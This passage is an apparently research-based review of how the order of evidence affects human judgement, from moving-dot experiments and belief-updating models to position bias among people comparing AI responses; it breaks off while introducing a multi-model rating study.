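Of the four mechanisms, only adaptive gain directly predicts that a change of source should matter, and that prediction depends on which features of the evidence have to match. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which people gave extra weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. But in Bagheri and colleagues' task both pulses always supported the same answer, so the boost could vanish only if it depended on the direction of motion. It would have to depend on place as well to vanish in Majidpour and colleagues' experiment, where the direction never changed. A boost that specific probably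 belongs to an early stage of vision, and there is little reason to expect a similar one when people weigh arguments or paragraphs.

The fourth mechanism is that people concentrate harder after a weak first pulse, whereas after a strong one they don't need to. If w₂ is 1.4 after a weak pulse and 1 after a strong one, the total is 1 + 2.8 = 3.8 with the strong pulse last and 2 + 1 = 3 with the strong pulse first, which is again a recency effect. It should persist when the source changes, since someone who learned little from the first source has just as much reason to concentrate on the second, although moving attention may itself impair performance.

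A preprint, *Recency bias; a strategy to compensate for the lack of evidence*, argues for this explanation using trials with one, two or three pulses of moving dots. With two pulses, people were only marginally more accurate when the stronger one came last. With three, they were more accurate when the third pulse was stronger than the first, but the order of neighbouring pulses made no clear difference. The preprint takes this as evidence that attention doesn't simply rise with time. When the analysis treated the first two pulses as a unit, people were significantly more accurate when the unit was weak and the third pulse strong than when the reverse was true.

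These results don't really separate the two explanations. Suppose attention rises steadily with time, giving the three pulses weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The difference between the first and third weights is then twice the difference between neighbouring ones, so with limited data it may be the only one to reach significance. The third pulse also outweighs the average of the first two, which gives the other result. It would be better to test whether the same later pulse has more influence after a weak pulse than after a strong one.

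Kiani and colleagues ran that test with two pulses and found no such dependence (coefficient 1.93, p = 0.89), but the standard error was 14.8. Their data are consistent with a change in the first pulse from 3.2% to 12.8% having any effect on the contribution of a 12.8% second pulse between a reduction of about 0.33 in log-odds and an increase of 0.38. Either extreme would be larger than the whole order effect, so the test doesn't settle whether the dependence exists.

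### Does later evidence usually count for more?

Presenting evidence in two pulses is unusual. Other experiments use a continuous stream, and primacy is common in them, though it depends on how long people watch and how quickly they have to answer.

In *Using Time-Varying Evidence to Test Models of Decision Dynamics*, Tsetsos, Gao and colleagues (2012) varied the time limit for answering questions about moving dots. When participants had 300 milliseconds to respond after the dots stopped, early evidence clearly counted for more. When they had one second, they weighed early and late evidence more equally. Presumably people who must answer at once prepare their answer while the dots are still moving, which makes them less open to later evidence.

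*Evidence against perfect integration of sensory information during perceptual decision making* describes a similar change in people who could answer whenever they liked. The researchers added brief pulses to a steady stream of moving dots and measured how these changed response times. When people decided quickly, early pulses had a strong effect and late ones did not. Mixing in trials that rewarded patience slowed the same people down, and the later pulses then started to have an effect.

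Bronfman, Brezis and Usher (2016), in *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, had 13 participants watch two flickering discs for one, two or three seconds and then choose the one that had been brighter overall. They briefly changed the brightness in one fifth of the viewing period at a time and measured how much each change affected the choice. When viewing lasted one or two seconds, changes in the first fifth affected the choice more than changes in the second, which is primacy. When it lasted three seconds, changes in the first and last fifths both had more effect than changes in the second. Two further experiments with ten people each showed the same pattern.

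A fixed leak or a simple bound can't produce a curve high at both ends, because each makes the weights either rise or fall from start to finish. Bronfman and colleagues therefore propose a model that keeps a separate running total for each answer. At first the two totals suppress each other strongly, so whichever gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Later the suppression weakens and the totals leak faster, so new evidence can overturn the early lead. The model predicts outright recency after about five seconds, but the experiments did not test this.

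Individuals also differ. In *Using Time-Varying Evidence to Test Models of Decision Dynamics*, two of the ten participants favoured early evidence when the dots moved for a short time, but this preference weakened or turned into recency when the dots moved for longer. Among Bronfman and colleagues' 33 participants, those who weighted the evidence more unevenly were less accurate (correlation −0.5, p = 0.003).

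Later evidence counts for more with some well-trained people in some versions of the two-pulse task, but this is not a general rule, even for simple judgements about what is on a screen. Changing the feedback, the time limit or the length of viewing may be enough to reverse the effect. It seems safer to say that people often weigh successive evidence unevenly, and that researchers have to measure whether earlier or later evidence counts for more in each task.

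Even less evidence supports the idea that a change of source removes recency, with only two experiments and eleven participants in total. The longest displays in these experiments lasted about three seconds, so we can't use them to predict the direction of the effect when someone reads for several minutes.

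## Does order matter less when written evidence comes from separate sources?

Reading a report, checking a claim or listening to a witness is much closer to a rater's work than watching dots. The evidence comes in words, over minutes, and people usually know who supplied it. "Source" also has its everyday meaning here of a newspaper, a witness or anyone else who provides information.

There is little sign that separate sources protect people from order effects when the evidence is written. Recency effects appear in experiments where the opposing statements came from different people, and the best-known theory of order effects in belief does not include the source as a factor. But almost no one seems to have tested this directly by presenting the same statements in both orders, sometimes from one source and sometimes from two.

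### The belief-adjustment model

The theory is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). It describes someone who holds a belief, meets a piece of evidence, adjusts the belief, and takes the adjusted belief to the next piece. In the version for judging whether a claim is true, belief runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and every item of evidence has a strength between 0 and 1. The rule has two halves:

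after a favourable item, new belief = old belief + β × (1 − old belief) × strength

after an unfavourable item, new belief = old belief − α × old belief × strength

Here β is the person's sensitivity to evidence for the claim, and α is their sensitivity to evidence against it. Both range from 0 (the person ignores such evidence) to 1 (full sensitivity).

A favourable item moves the current belief part of the way towards 1, and an unfavourable item moves it part of the way towards 0. The same unfavourable item therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

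Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a bridge is closed. They then read one report that it is closed and one that it is open, each with a strength of 0.6, and they are fully sensitive to both.

- If the favourable report comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.
- If the unfavourable report comes first, belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

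After reading the same two reports, the person thinks the bridge is probably open or probably closed, depending on which report came last. This recency effect arises because the first report moves the person's belief away from the conclusion the second one supports, so the second report changes it more.

In general, if the strengths are a and b, the two final beliefs differ by αβab, whatever the person believed at the start. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two reports with a strength of 0.2 would produce a difference of only 0.04, so the model predicts large order effects when strong items conflict and very small ones when weak items do. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports results that fit this prediction. Participants showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart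 in value. They still showed it after training meant to help them understand the task.

When both items are favourable, the order effect disappears. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.3, belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.86 in one order, and from 0.5 to 0.65 to 0.86 in the other. The stronger item leaves 40% of the gap between belief and 1, and the weaker item leaves 70%, so either order leaves 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the original gap. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who check companies' accounts. Order should make no difference to them when the evidence is all good or all bad.

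In the dots experiment by Bagheri and colleagues, both pulses always supported the same answer, so the model's rule predicts no order effect for a change of source to remove. The recency in that experiment must therefore have come from a different mechanism from the one in the bridge example.

Hogarth and Einhorn do have a second version, for estimating an amount instead of judging a claim. In that version the person averages:

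new belief = old belief + w × (value of the item − old belief)

Here w is the weight given to the new item. Order matters even when the items agree. If w is 0.5 and the person starts at 0.5, items worth 0.9 and then 0.6 lead to 0.65, while the reverse order leads to 0.725. Someone who keeps a running impression of a long answer's quality while reading it may be doing something like this.

Neither version of the model has a term for where the evidence comes from. A source could still matter indirectly, by changing how strong an item seems. For example, if a reader takes two reports more seriously because they come from separate newspapers, so that each has a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the order effect grows from 0.36 to 0.49. So if the model is right and separate sources are more convincing, they should increase the recency effect.

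### Judging as you go, or once at the end

The worked example assumes that people update their belief after every item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call step-by-step judgement. In end-of-sequence judgement, people give one answer after seeing everything. Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for conflicting evidence depend on which kind of judgement people make, how long the series is (long means about seventeen items or more), and whether the items are simple or complex.

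| Series | Judgement after each item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

When people see a few simple items and judge only at the end, they are thought to start from the first item, lump the others together and adjust too little for them. Complex items are too much to hold in mind at once, so people update their judgement as they go, even when nobody asks them to, and the later items again carry more weight. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new evidence as they tire or their opinions harden, so the early items keep more of their influence.

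A legal experiment casts doubt on the prediction for short and complex series. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado had 159 people read a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman whose conviction for murdering her two baby sons was later overturned. Participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and either side could come first. Of the participants, 81 estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other 78 did so only after each set of four.

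In the step-by-step group, the final probability of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. This recency effect of 19 percentage points was large enough to change verdicts. In the other group, order had no significant effect on the probability or the verdict, although the model predicts recency for a task this complex.

The second result is weaker than it looks. The reported test statistics imply a recency effect of about five points even among the people who judged in sets, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +15. On the final ratings alone, the difference between the two groups is borderline (p about 0.06). The significant interaction that Qiao and Lagnado report also uses the judgements people made halfway through.

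Their second study has a similar limitation. They gave 93 people the first set of evidence piece by piece and the second set all at once, to test whether recency depended on reading the *later* evidence piece by piece. The final probability of guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last (p = 0.28). This difference is compatible with anything from a small primacy effect to a 15-point recency effect. Judging the evidence all at once probably reduces recency, but these studies don't show that it removes the effect.

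Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if she were innocent. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a predicted belief:

new odds of guilt = old odds × (probability of the evidence if guilty ÷ probability if innocent)

In the step-by-step group, the predictions did not differ significantly from people's answers at any single stage. This seems at odds with an order effect, because the rule only multiplies, and multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result. Order may have changed how strong each piece of evidence seemed, or people may have made small errors that added up. The stage-by-stage comparison could easily miss this accumulated error, because each prediction started from the participant's own previous answer and so included any earlier mistake.

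The step-by-step group showed a large recency effect even though prosecution and defence are about as separate as two sources can be and everyone in the group knew which side each piece of evidence supported.

### Experiments with more than one source

Other research on juries is divided. Qiao and Lagnado list several studies that found recency effects with different kinds of evidence, such as DNA results and an alibi. Pennington (1982) argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure well enough. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of witnesses and testimony, and found a primacy effect. Pinelli (2022) also describes the results as mixed for pairs of opposing messages outside the courtroom.

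The experiments that come closest to varying both order and source are more than fifty years old. Rosenbaum and Levin (1968), in *Impression formation as a function of source credibility and order of presentation*, had undergraduates rate how favourable an impression they formed of a series of people. Two contradictory sentences described each person, one with positive adjectives and the other with negative ones. In the experimental conditions, each sentence also gave the occupation of its source, and the researchers had measured beforehand how much people trusted information from each occupation. They varied the credibility of the sources and the order of the sentences.

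The sources' credibility changed the ratings, but there was also a reliable recency effect, meaning that the later description had more influence. Naming the people behind two conflicting descriptions therefore did not remove the order effect. The experiment did not test whether order matters less when the descriptions come from separate sources, because it compared more credible sources with less credible ones rather than one source with two.

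Rosenbaum and Levin explained their results with a weighted average, in which information from a more credible source gets a larger weight. In a companion experiment from the same year, *Impression formation as a function of the relative amounts of information presented*, one adjective from a highly credible source had more than twice the effect of one from a source with low credibility. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) used the same family of models and divided the problem into how a source changes the value of its information and how people combine information from several sources.

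Credibility and order can both matter without interfering much with each other. For example, suppose the positive sentence is worth +1 and the negative sentence −1, and whichever comes second gets 1.5 times the weight of the first.

- With equally credible sources, the impression is −0.2 if the positive sentence comes first and +0.2 if it comes second.
- If the positive source is twice as credible, the impressions are +0.14 and +0.50.

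Doubling one source's credibility improves the impression in both orders, but the gap between the orders shrinks only from 0.40 to 0.36. An experiment could therefore show that people pay close attention to sources, even though nearly all of the original order effect remains.

Order effects can also persist when the pieces of evidence are of different kinds. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants used an aircraft's route and identification to decide whether it was hostile or commercial. These are separate sources in roughly the way that two instruments are. Participants learned from a series of examples how well each piece of information predicted the answer, but their judgements still generally followed the belief-adjustment model. No condition used two pieces of information of the same kind, so it is unknown whether the effect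 would have been larger in that case.

Older research on persuasion found different order effects with one source than with two, though only across separate experiments. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, summarises this work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues. When different communicators argued the two sides of an issue, with the order counterbalanced, a few groups showed primacy but most showed recency. When a single communication gave contradictory information about a stranger, with one block describing an introvert and the other an extrovert, the first block dominated people's impressions.

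At face value, one source gave primacy and two sources gave recency. This differs from the dot experiments, where one source gave recency and two gave roughly no order effect. But the topics, materials and questions also differed, so the number of sources may have had nothing to do with it. In the stranger experiment, doing arithmetic between the two blocks was enough to turn primacy into recency. A warning about first impressions did the same, and worked best when it came before both blocks. A new speaker may have a similar effect just by providing a break.

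People who heard one side and then wrote down their opinion for publication were harder to persuade with the second side, while people who wrote anonymously were not. Asking for a judgement halfway through can therefore increase the influence of either the early or the late evidence, depending on whether people feel they have to stand by what they said.

One fairly convincing reason to expect the source to matter is that readers know writers choose where to put their arguments. In three studies, *Inferring the importance of arguments* (2003) found that people expect the most important arguments at a particular point in a message, and that arguments placed there have the most influence. When the researchers gave participants reason to think this expectation didn't apply, the order effect went away. *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007) reports the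 same pattern and adds that arguments in the expected place had more influence because people thought they were more important.

This kind of order effect depends on someone choosing the order. An author may save a point for the end to signal that it matters, but the order of two witnesses' statements carries no such signal if a computer shuffled them. Separate sources might therefore reduce the effect, provided readers realise that nobody arranged the statements. But telling readers that a single author's points are in random order would also reduce it, which suggests that the shuffling would be responsible rather than the second source. Neither paper varied the number of sources, so this remains a guess.

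### Looking different and being independent

"Separate" can mean two things. Two reports are statistically independent if, once the truth is known, an error in one gives no information about errors in the other. For a claim H and reports r₁ and r₂, this means

P(r₁ and r₂, given H) = P(r₁, given H) × P(r₂, given H)

and the same has to hold if H is false. Looking different is a matter of names, styles and formats, and it guarantees none of this.

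Suppose two newspapers say that a bridge is closed, and each gets such things right 80% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed. One report turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1. If the newspapers checked separately, the two reports together give odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the bridge is closed. If the second newspaper copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, however different the two articles look. A single source can also provide independent evidence, as when one surveyor measures the bridge twice and the errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

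The dot experiment is like the surveyor example. The computer placed the dots at random again for every pulse, so the chance errors on the screen were just as independent when the directions matched as when they were at right angles, even though motion at right angles looked different.

Independence affects how strongly two reports together support a claim, but not which report should count for more. If the second newspaper copied the first, the correct odds are 4 to 1 whichever one the reader sees first, and if they checked separately, the odds are 16 to 1 in either order. An order effect is a mistake in both cases, so there is no logical reason for independence to remove it.

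Order could matter less with separate sources because of how readers treat copied evidence. A reader who notices that the second article copies the first should give it almost no weight, since it contains nothing new. This would look like primacy to a researcher measuring the weight of each position. With separate sources, the reader would have no such reason to discount the second article, and the apparent primacy would go away. But this explanation requires readers to notice what their sources have in common, and they often don't.

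In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2017) measured this failure, which they call correlation neglect. Participants estimated a hidden number from four computer-generated signals, each equal to that number plus random error. In the control condition, they saw all four signals directly. In the correlated condition, they saw the first signal, then three messages that each averaged it with one of the other signals. The first signal was therefore part of everything they read, but they had enough information to work out all four.

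If the signals are 100, 40, 60 and 80, the best estimate is their average, 70. The messages are 100, 70, 80 and 90, and a person who treats these as four separate pieces of evidence gets 85, which gives the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. Enke and Zimmermann score where each participant falls between these two answers, from 0 for fully correcting for the overlap to 1 for ignoring it.

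Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median score was 0.68 with correlated messages and 0.05 in the control condition, with 47 people in each. In the example, a score of 0.68 means an estimate of about 80. Raising the stakes so that participants earned nearly twice as much on average barely reduced the bias (0.65). The size of the bias depended on the version of the task, with a median of 0.39 in a robustness check, and varied a great deal between individuals.

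In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0.00. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the calculation but approach the problem wrongly once it becomes moderately complicated. Drawing their attention to the correlation and the underlying signals greatly changed their estimates.

People can miss the overlap between sources of written claims even when there is nothing to calculate. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) compared a true consensus, where agreeing reports rest on independent primary sources, with a false one, where they all rest on a single primary source. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both.

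This may partly be because people couldn't tell how independent the "independent" sources were. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested that explanation in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*. When they made the independence of the underlying data clear, people were better at telling true consensus from false. This fits what happened in the number task when people's attention was drawn to the correlation, and suggests that people can use information about independence but seldom look for it unprompted.

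None of these three studies was designed to measure order effects, so they don't show whether recency would change if readers understood where their evidence came from. But they make it unlikely that separate sources would automatically reduce recency. Readers can infer very little about whether two statements share errors from the different names on them, just as agreement among several raters can reflect a shared bias. Two AI answers in quite different styles may repeat the same mistake from the same web page, and a rater who knows only that different models wrote them can't tell whether this has happened.

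## How does order affect a comparison between two responses?

When a rater compares two responses, recency weighting helps the later one if it is good and hurts it if it is bad. Experiments with lights, tunes and pictures mostly show this pattern when people judge two things one after the other. The pattern may not hold when both are presented together.

### Why a comparison is not a sum

In the two-pulse experiments, both pulses supported the same answer, so people could add them up. A rater who compares two responses has to subtract, because anything good about response 1 is a reason not to choose response 2. For a rater who reads response 1 first, this gives

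log-odds of choosing response 2 = w₂q₂ − w₁q₁ + c

Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the two responses relative to a typical response, so a good response scores above 0 and a bad one below 0. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each response's quality counts, and the constant c is the position bias. Recency weighting means that w₂ is larger than w₁. If both weights are 1 and c is 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

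Suppose w₁ is 0.8, w₂ is 1.0 and there is no constant.

- If both responses are equally good, at +2, the log-odds are 1.0 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = +0.4, and the rater chooses the second 60% of the time.
- If both are equally bad, at −2, the log-odds are −0.4, and the rater chooses the second 40% of the time.

With equal numbers of good and bad pairs, the second response wins exactly half the time. Someone who only counted wins by position would conclude that order had no effect.

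The table shows how often the second of two equally good responses wins under recency weighting (0.8 and 1.0), under position bias (c = 0.2), and under both together.

| Quality of both responses | Recency weighting | Position bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+2) | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Typical (0) | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Bad (−2) | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| All three pooled | 50% | 55% | 55% |

The last two columns have the same pooled figure, so you can't distinguish position bias alone from position bias combined with recency weighting by counting wins.

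A count of wins can also suggest position bias where there is none. Suppose a rater is used to weaker models, so the average response in the batch is at +1 by that rater's standards. The log-odds that the second of two average responses wins are then 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2, so it wins 55% of the time even though c is zero. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs an independent measure of quality and has to check whether the later response's advantage differs between good pairs and bad ones.

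### The time-order error

In 1860, Gustav Fechner noticed that when people lift two weights in turn and say which is heavier, their answer depends partly on which they lifted first. This is the time-order error, a systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate the first of two things being compared. Researchers have since found it in hearing, vision and taste, as *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* notes.

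The time-order error often changes direction depending on whether the things being compared are strong or weak. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver treated the error as a constant by adding a fixed order term to the Bradley-Terry model. A constant always favours the same position, so it can't capture these changes.

The Swedish psychologist Åke Hellström proposed the sensation weighting model to explain this. Hellström, in *Time-order effects for aesthetic preference*, writes the perceived difference between two stimuli as

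d = k{[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)r₁] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)r₂]}

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the perceived magnitudes of the earlier and later stimulus, s₁ and s₂ are their weights, and k sets the scale. The reference levels r₁ and r₂ stand for roughly what the person has come to expect. The person therefore compares two blends, each made partly of the stimulus itself and partly of the reference level.

If both reference levels equal r, and q is the distance of a stimulus from r, then each blend equals r + sq. The two r's cancel, leaving

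d = k(s₁q₁ − s₂q₂)

This is the weighted comparison above, with the sign reversed because d measures how far the earlier stimulus exceeds the later one. For two equal stimuli, d becomes k(s₁ − s₂)q. If the later stimulus has more weight, people will favour it when both stimuli are above the reference level and the earlier one when both are below.

Hellström attributes the blending to noisy memory. When someone has partly forgotten a stimulus, filling the gap with an average makes the comparison more accurate overall. A rater who can't quite remember how good response 1 was would therefore be sensible to guess that it was closer to typical. But this makes a good response 1 seem worse than it was and a bad one seem better, which produces an order effect.

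### Two spots of light

Patching, Englund and Hellström (2008), in *Time- and space-order effects in timed brightness discrimination of paired visual stimuli*, tested whether order adds a constant bias to a comparison or changes the weight each stimulus gets. In their first experiment, 40 people saw two spots of light, one after the other, and chose the brighter one. Each spot lasted 200 milliseconds, with a gap of 400 to 3,200 milliseconds between them. Each person did 1,600 trials over four days. Half the people used the left key for "first" and half used the right key. This made no reliable difference, so a habit of pressing one key can't explain the results.

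The researchers report the order effect in log-odds for five levels of average brightness. The table converts the effect to percentages for the dimmest level, the brightest level and the average of all five. The last column is a rough estimate based on the published difference between the weights and the published slope relating choices to the difference in brightness.

| Gap (milliseconds) | Later spot chosen, dimmest pairs | Later spot chosen, brightest pairs | Later spot chosen, all pairs | Weight of earlier spot, as a share of the later one's |
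|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51.5% | 55.7% | 53.5% | 84% |
| 800 | 45.0% | 51.5% | 48.3% | 75% |
| 1,600 | 46.3% | 52.0% | 49.5% | 70% |
| 3,200 | 47.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 59% |

After a gap of 1,600 milliseconds, people chose the later spot almost exactly half the time overall, as in the invented example, but less than half the time when both spots were dim and more than half when both were bright. The difference between the two spots' weights was significant at every gap (p = 0.02 for the shortest and p = 0.001 for the rest), and it grew as the gap got longer. The earlier spot's estimated weight fell by about 40% and the later spot's by less than 20%, as would be expected if memory fades.

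A second analysis of the same data, which tested directly whether the combined brightness of the two spots affected the choice, gave weaker evidence. At the 3,200-millisecond gap, the researchers report p = 0.056, which the test statistic shows is a one-sided value. The pattern across gaps and brightness levels is consistent enough to make a constant order effect unlikely, but the size of the effect is less certain than 64,000 trials might suggest.

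### Which one do you prefer?

Raters often have to say which of two responses is nicer to read. That is a matter of preference, unlike which of two spots is brighter, but order seems to have a similar effect. Hellström describes an experiment by Koh (1967) in which people heard two excerpts of music six seconds apart and said which was more pleasant. Other listeners had already rated the excerpts. People tended to prefer the later of two equally pleasant excerpts and the earlier of two equally unpleasant ones.

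Hellström repeated the comparison with shorter material and measured each person's tastes. In one experiment, 32 students saw pairs of colour patterns, each shown for a tenth of a second. In the other, 30 people heard pairs of seven-note jingles. Each experiment used five items, and each participant compared every possible pair in both orders at four different gaps, making 80 comparisons. Participants could also answer that they couldn't decide.

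Hellström scored each pattern or jingle by counting how often the person chose it over the others. Each one appeared first as often as second, so a constant preference for either position couldn't change its score. He then estimated how strongly the scores of the earlier and later items predicted each choice. The later item's score was the stronger predictor for both the patterns (p = 0.021) and the jingles (p = 0.010).

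The overall preference for one position was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.085 for patterns and 0.35 for jingles), but it leaned towards the later item in both, so there may have been a small effect. Hellström thinks the plain grey screen and the rumble of the computer's fan lowered people's reference level, so the average pattern or jingle seemed good by comparison. Recency weighting would then look like a slight position bias. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results.

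### An internal reference that moves

If the later item has more weight, people should notice changes in it more easily. Psychologists can test this by keeping one item (the standard) at a fixed value and varying the other. They then measure the threshold, which is the difference at which a person answers correctly 75% of the time.

A 75% chance corresponds to log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.10. With a typical response as the standard and the weights from the earlier example, the other response has to differ from the standard by 1.10 / 1.0 = 1.10 if the rater reads it second, but by 1.10 / 0.8 = 1.37 if first. A constant can't produce this difference, because it shifts the answers in one direction without changing raters' sensitivity.

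*Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) combined the experiments that measured the threshold in both orders. The threshold was usually lower when the standard came before the varying item. The average difference was 0.61 standard deviations for judgements of duration (95% interval 0.40 to 0.82) and 0.86 for other judgements, such as brightness or weight (0.65 to 1.07). The second figure is based on only seven results. The researchers also found their studies by following references from one paper to the next, which could easily miss experiments that found no order effect.

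Some psychologists have argued that the difference is an artefact of how researchers estimate thresholds. Ellinghaus and colleagues think this is unlikely because the experiments used such varied methods. They are less sure about the cause, and one of the main candidates besides sensation weighting is the internal reference model of Dyjas, Bausenhart and Ulrich. In this model, people compare the later item with a running average, which they update with the earlier item on every trial:

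Iₙ = g × Iₙ₋₁ + (1 − g) × X₁

Dₙ = Iₙ − X₂

Iₙ is the internal reference on the current trial, Iₙ₋₁ is the reference from the previous trial, and X₁ and X₂ are the perceived magnitudes of the earlier and later items. g, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the previous reference gets. If Dₙ is positive, the person judges the earlier item to be greater.

For a rater with g at 0.2 and a leftover reference of 0 (typical), this gives response 1 a weight of 0.8 and response 2 a weight of 1.0, the same as before. But suppose a run of good responses has left the reference at +1. If the next two responses are both typical, the reference becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, which is 0.2 above the quality of response 2. If that difference is in log-odds, the rater chooses response 2 only 45% of the time.

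So carryover from earlier pairs can look like a temporary position bias. It should fade quickly when g is this small. The first response of the previous pair has a weight of 0.16 in the current reference, and that of the pair before it has a weight of about 0.03.

Some experiments with very brief stimuli and very short gaps have found that the earlier item gets more weight than the later one. The sensation weighting model allows this, but the internal reference model does not. *Duration discrimination* also reports that the internal reference model works poorly when the standard is not fixed. It cites *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) for the claim that only sensation weighting accounts for the full range of order effects. Raters have no fixed standard, since both responses change with every prompt, so sensation weighting seems the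 better starting point. The internal reference model is still useful for its prediction about earlier pairs.

Both models allow for position bias. In the version in *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, people compare Dₙ with a fixed threshold. That threshold can differ from zero, so it has the same function as c.

### Comparing feature by feature

A response has many parts, and a rater may compare the parts instead of two overall impressions. In an account that Houston, Sherman and Baker developed in the late 1980s, people start with one option, usually the one they have just seen, and check its features against the other option. Shared features cancel out, and the starting option's distinctive features count for more than the other's. *Order effects in sequentially judged options due to the direction of comparison* (Bruine de Bruin and Keren, 2003) applies this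 idea to options that people judge one after another.

This is the direction-of-comparison effect. It resembles recency weighting, but it depends on whether the responses' *distinctive* features are good or bad, which can differ from whether the responses are good or bad overall. Suppose both responses to the bread question explain the chemistry well, which is worth +3 to each. Response 1 also has a rambling introduction and response 2 has a confusing last paragraph, each worth −1. Both responses are good overall, at +2.

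- If the rater compares overall quality, with weights of 0.8 and 1.0, the log-odds are +0.4, and response 2 wins 60% of the time.
- If the shared explanation cancels out and only the flaws remain, the log-odds are 1.0 × (−1) − 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2, and response 2 wins 45% of the time.

Raters often compare responses that have much in common, especially when one model wrote both. If the direction-of-comparison account is right, researchers would need to know how the responses in each pair differ, as well as whether the pair is good or bad, to detect the order effect.

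Hodges's *Reasons for the Referent* reports two studies in which college-aged participants considered pairs of student government candidates or courses. The options in each pair either shared good features and had distinctive bad ones, or shared bad features and had distinctive good ones. Asking participants to list reasons before rating the options reduced the order effect. Perhaps writing reasons makes people return to features of the earlier option that they would otherwise neglect.

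The wording of the question can also set the direction of a comparison. In *Asking comparative questions*, Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995) report four studies with 118 students and 617 adults. Hellström gives two results from the students. When the answer options named tennis before soccer, as in "tennis is more exciting than soccer", 35% found tennis more exciting, but 77% did when soccer came first. The students also compared their male and female teachers, and 55% found the men more empathic when the question named men first, but only 12% did when it named women first.

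The advantage therefore went to whichever sport was named second, but to whichever group of teachers was named first. Wänke later suggested that people asked to compare X with Y concentrate on the features of X, but she did not explain why order had opposite effects on the two questions. Hellström proposes that the option named first has less weight, and that students rate sports above average and teachers below. This fits the sensation weighting model well, but he had no ratings of sports or teachers to check it against, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits just two questions.

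### When both responses stay on the screen

In most of these experiments, participants could no longer see the earlier item when the later one appeared. Raters comparing AI responses can usually see both and reread either, so their memory of response 1 doesn't necessarily fade.

In a second experiment by Patching and colleagues, another 40 people saw two spots of light side by side for 200 milliseconds, between 10 and 80 millimetres apart, and chose the brighter one. The weights of the left and right spots did not differ significantly at any distance. The largest estimated difference was 0.16, compared with 0.74 to 1.61 when the spots appeared one after the other. This is good evidence that the difference in weights depends on seeing the spots one at a time.

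The results hinted at ordinary position bias instead. Averaged over brightness levels, the published log-odds imply that people chose the right-hand spot about 52% of the time when the spots were closest together, and the left-hand spot about 54% of the time when they were furthest apart. The researchers did not find this reliable.

However, people can take in two spots at a glance, but they have to read two long responses one after the other, even when both are on screen. The effect of rereading should therefore depend on what causes the order effect. If the cause is fading memory, rereading response 1 should restore most of its weight, and perhaps make it the fresher of the two. If the cause is the direction of comparison, rereading may do little, because a rater might go back to response 1 only to check whether it contains the points that stood out in response 2.

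Rereading also makes the effect harder to measure, because a response's position no longer shows when the rater read it. Suppose 70% of raters finish with the right-hand response and 30% with the left-hand one, and all weight the last response they read at 1.0 and the other at 0.8. When both responses are at +2, the right-hand one wins 60% of the time if read last and 40% if read first, so it wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the time overall. If half the raters finished on each side, it would win 50% of the time for both good and bad pairs, even though every rater still gave more weight to the response they read last.

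## How large are order effects in people who rate AI outputs?

When two equally good AI responses appear side by side, the one in the favoured position seems to win about 53 or 54% of the time. This estimate comes from two data sets, and in one of them better models, rather than order, may explain the difference.

Researchers know less about carryover. Most measurements come from people who judged tweets, pairs of sentences or circles rather than AI outputs. Some effects were too small to detect, and the largest was a shift of about 14 percentage points in the chance of giving a particular label.

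### Four models on one screen

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the effect of position. The researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier, and each person did up to four trials. In each trial, they wrote a prompt, saw replies from four anonymous models in four panels, talked to the models for at least two minutes, and then ranked them. The models were shuffled between panels, so without an order effect each panel should have held the favourite in 25% of trials.

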